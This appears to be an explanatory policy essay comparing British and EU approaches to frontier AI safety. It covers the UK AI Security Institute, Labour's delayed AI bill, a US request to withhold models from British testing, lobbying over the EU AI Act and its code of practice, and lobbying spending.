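The institute tests advanced models, often before release, and briefs ministers on what it finds. It has more than a hundred technical experts, according to the AI minister, Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests, and note that several other national institutes use its testing software. Cavanaugh and Camilleri aren't neutral, since they want the institute to have a larger role. But the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, made up of Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat MPs, also called its work "invaluable" in *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

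In February 2025 the Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The announcement came three days after JD Vance's speech in Paris against heavy regulation, and it dropped the subjects that American conservatives disliked most. Ministers may have wanted to please Washington, but the institute kept its work on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. That July it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend.

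Critics did attack the experts in Britain. In September 2023 Politico published *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans*, which linked some of the government's advisers to effective altruism. In 2024, as Tech Monitor reported, a House of Lords committee argued that a narrow focus on safety could make Britain fall behind. The committee was questioning the government's priorities, which is much less damaging to an expert than an accusation about motives.

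Despite both criticisms, the institute kept the support of three prime ministers from two parties. On November 29, 2026, its leaders wrote to Andy Burnham, who had taken office in July. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, quotes their view that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them," though they remained "highly uncertain." Burnham read that conclusion to MPs the next day, including the uncertainty, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

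Prime Minister Burnham's remarks strongly suggest that he believes his safety experts. They had some advantages over their American counterparts. Taxpayers fund their institute, so it is hard to dismiss as a billionaire's project, and its staff can show ministers their own test results. A cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, probably aided by AI, also helped their case days before Burnham spoke.

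### The missing British bill

Labour won the 2024 election promising binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. The planned bill would have required those companies to give models to the institute for testing, according to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*. The government also promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*.

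British business seems to have reacted fairly mildly. Marc Warner, who ran the AI company Faculty, told BusinessCloud that tighter rules for frontier systems were sensible, but warned against overreach. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank close to Labour, said the bill should be narrow and the safety institute should stay out of regulation. Its largest donor is Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle, whose foundation had given or pledged at least £257 million by 2025. Ellison has a large stake in AI, but his money doesn't appear to have bought opposition to having a safety law at all.

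Ministers still delayed the bill, deciding in early 2025 to put it off until at least the summer. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* cites anonymous Labour sources who told The Guardian that the aim was to please the Trump administration. Board Stewardship's *UK Delays AI Rules In Favour Of Comprehensive Legislation* reports that later that year, after a backlash from artists, ministers decided on a broader bill that would also cover copyright. This tied a fairly popular safety measure to one of the most bitter disputes in British technology policy. *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (Jones, 2026) notes that the government's program for the new session, announced on May 13, 2026, contained no AI bill. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) found AI measures scattered across other bills instead.

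At Labour's party conference in late September, Narayan said he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill." He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because the country lacked the data centers to build it and copyright law made training a frontier model illegal. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), a technology lawyer says this overstated the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, but the law doesn't ban training frontier models. Narayan also missed the point of the original bill, which was to test models that British people use, wherever companies build them.

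Burnham responded to the institute's letter by chairing a new cabinet committee on AI and seeking a "Manchester Compact" among the G20 countries in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) also points to another £500 million in the budget, though that covers cyber defenses and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as model testing. The next day, Khan noted in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (2026) that the government still hadn't committed to new AI laws.

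### Believed, funded and still without a law

British ministers have been much more willing to believe the experts than to legislate. They can act on a warning by giving the institute money or taking its advice to a summit without provoking a fight with an American company, whereas a law might provoke one.

Voluntary cooperation also made a law look less urgent. As long as companies let the institute test their models, ministers could reasonably ask what a bill would add, and worry that compulsion would damage a good relationship with the companies. But cooperation was never complete. According to Computer Weekly, MPs were already concerned in 2024 by reports that the institute couldn't get access to some models before release.

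The UK AI Security Institute's weakness became obvious in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from it until US agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1. A US official said that the developers were American companies and that the White House wanted to be sure its own systems were secure first. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the administration then reversed its decision. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

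This is the best evidence of American influence over British safety experts, and it had nothing to do with their credibility. Companies could cut off the institute's access even though ministers, MPs and the companies themselves respected its work. The abandoned bill would have helped only partly, because a company facing both a British duty to share a model and a White House request to withhold it might have delayed its British launch.

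The evidence that American pressure delayed the bill is weaker, because it rests largely on anonymous sources. Ministers also wanted AI investment to revive a slow economy, and in September 2025 American technology companies promised £31 billion of it. Ministers may have delayed the bill to attract that investment without anyone asking them to.

Parliament has been more willing than the government to support binding rules on AI. By December 2025, more than 100 members across both houses had backed such rules for the most powerful systems as part of a campaign by ControlAI, the nonprofit that sponsors YouTube videos. A year later, *Guardrails for growth* listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to demand access to a model, require incident reports or stop a release. The experts have evidently persuaded many of the people who would vote on a bill, but those people don't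 control whether the government introduces one.

### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the AI Act

In the EU, companies lobbied over a law that was already well advanced. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act mostly regulated particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament added duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. In November 2023, weeks before negotiations ended, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing those duties with codes of conduct that would initially carry no penalties.

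Two startups, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, had pressed for something similar, arguing that the law should govern applications and not the underlying models. Both had unusually good political access. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised Mistral and owned shares in it, and Germany's economy minister, Robert Habeck, had appeared with Aleph Alpha to celebrate a large funding round. The EU commissioner Thierry Breton accused Mistral of defending its business rather than the public interest.

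But France and Germany had a sincere interest, independent of any lobbying, in protecting the few European companies able to compete with OpenAI. European and American interests also overlapped more than they appeared to. Days after the final deal, Mistral announced a €385 million investment led by Andreessen Horowitz, and Microsoft became a partner two months later.

The three governments lost the main argument. Under the deal of December 2023, all developers of general-purpose models must document how they train them, with lighter duties for many open models. The law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents, or face fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The lobbying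 may still have softened the law, since negotiators left much of the detail to a later code of practice.

### Experts write the code

The Commission asked 13 independent experts to lead the drafting of that code, and about a thousand participants commented. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical measures to reduce risk, where he helped decide what companies would have to do to comply with the law. At the time, critics in the United States were describing people like him as part of a doomer network.

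The final code, published in July 2025, asks developers of the riskiest models to assess four dangers in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It also calls for independent outside evaluation, with some exceptions. SB 53, which Newsom signed two months later, did not require this. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that refuse must show that they meet the law's binding duties some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed. xAI accepted only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

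Developers also strongly influenced the text. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, found that model developers got dedicated workshops with the drafters, while most other participants got only written comments and online votes on one another's questions. The US mission to the EU also objected to the draft. So the experts couldn't write whatever they liked, despite their leading role, but the safety chapter kept most of what they had wanted.

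### The 2025 letters and the new timetable

A week before the code came out, dozens of European chief executives, including those of Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission in an open letter to pause the AI Act's main obligations for two years. General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm that had invested in Mistral, had helped launch the campaign behind the letter, the EU AI Champions Initiative. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause.

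Four months later the Commission proposed delaying part of the law. Rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, would move from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states settled on those dates in May 2026.

The companies had got much of what they asked for, although their letter was only one of several causes. The bodies writing the technical standards were badly behind schedule, so companies would have had to comply without knowing exactly how. The Trump administration was also threatening tariffs over European technology rules. Nobody outside the Commission can say how much each cause mattered.

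The delay, though, was a smaller defeat for AI safety experts than it seemed from the headlines. The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 as planned, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The delay most hurt people worried about unfair hiring software and other harms that are already happening.

### What the lobbying figures cover

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl estimated in 2025 that the digital industry spent €151 million a year on lobbying EU institutions, up from €113 million two years earlier. They added up what 733 companies and associations had declared in the EU's transparency register. The total covers all digital policy, including privacy, competition and online content, and no public record shows what share concerned AI. It also excludes lobbying of national governments, where Mistral and Aleph Alpha had their greatest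 success.

Britain has no comparable figure. Its lobbying register covers only consultants who lobby ministers or top officials for clients, and doesn't record how much they spend. Ministers publish lists of their meetings, but a meeting with a chief executive costs almost nothing and can be worth more than a year of consultants' fees.

These sums aren't directly comparable to a super PAC's budget, because American companies also pay for lobbying. Comparing Meta's lobbying in the two places is more useful. The company declared about €10 million a year for lobbying the EU and about $24 million for lobbying the US federal government in 2024. Its American spending was larger even before it put $45 million into a super PAC for state politics.

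| | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded money | $80.8 million in disclosed contributions to Leading the Future, for elections | No public total | €151 million a year, for lobbying on all digital policy |
| Typical criticism | Experts are "doomers" in a paid network | Too much focus on safety, too little on growth | Rules will hold back European companies |
| Binding rules for frontier models | Some state laws, no federal safety law | None | AI Act |

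The middle row is an impression, since nobody has used the same method to count attacks on experts in all three places. Politico's British article shows that the American accusation reached Britain, but it doesn't seem to have become a slogan for senior officials there, as it did in Washington.

### Why the comparison is so rough

Neither Britain nor the EU has AI super PACs, but the EU has a binding AI law and Britain does not. This shows that legislation can stall without election money. Such money could still make a large difference in the United States, because the three political systems differ in many other ways.

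A British government with a large majority can usually pass what it wants, and Labour won 411 of 650 seats in 2024. Opponents of a bill therefore need to persuade only a few ministers, and threatening individual MPs would waste money. In the EU, the AI Act needed the support of the Parliament and most national governments, which gave lobbyists more places to intervene but also made it hard for any one government to block the law. Neither Britain nor the EU has only two competing parties, so labeling experts as one side's allies does less harm.

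Britain and the EU also have a small AI industry of their own. Britain's best-known AI developer, DeepMind, belongs to Google, and Europe has only a handful of developers like Mistral. A strict law would fall mainly on American companies. European politicians therefore risk less at home by supporting one, but they are exposed to pressure from Washington. The companies have much more at stake in American law, so they might not have funded a European super PAC even if the rules had allowed it.

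American opponents warn that safety rules would give China the lead, while European and British politicians worry about falling behind both the United States and China and depending on foreign models. As a result, some want lighter rules and others want more control over imported models. If Congress passed the Senate's draft on unsafe models and Britain introduced its own bill soon afterwards, that would be fairly good evidence that fear of Washington had been holding British ministers back.
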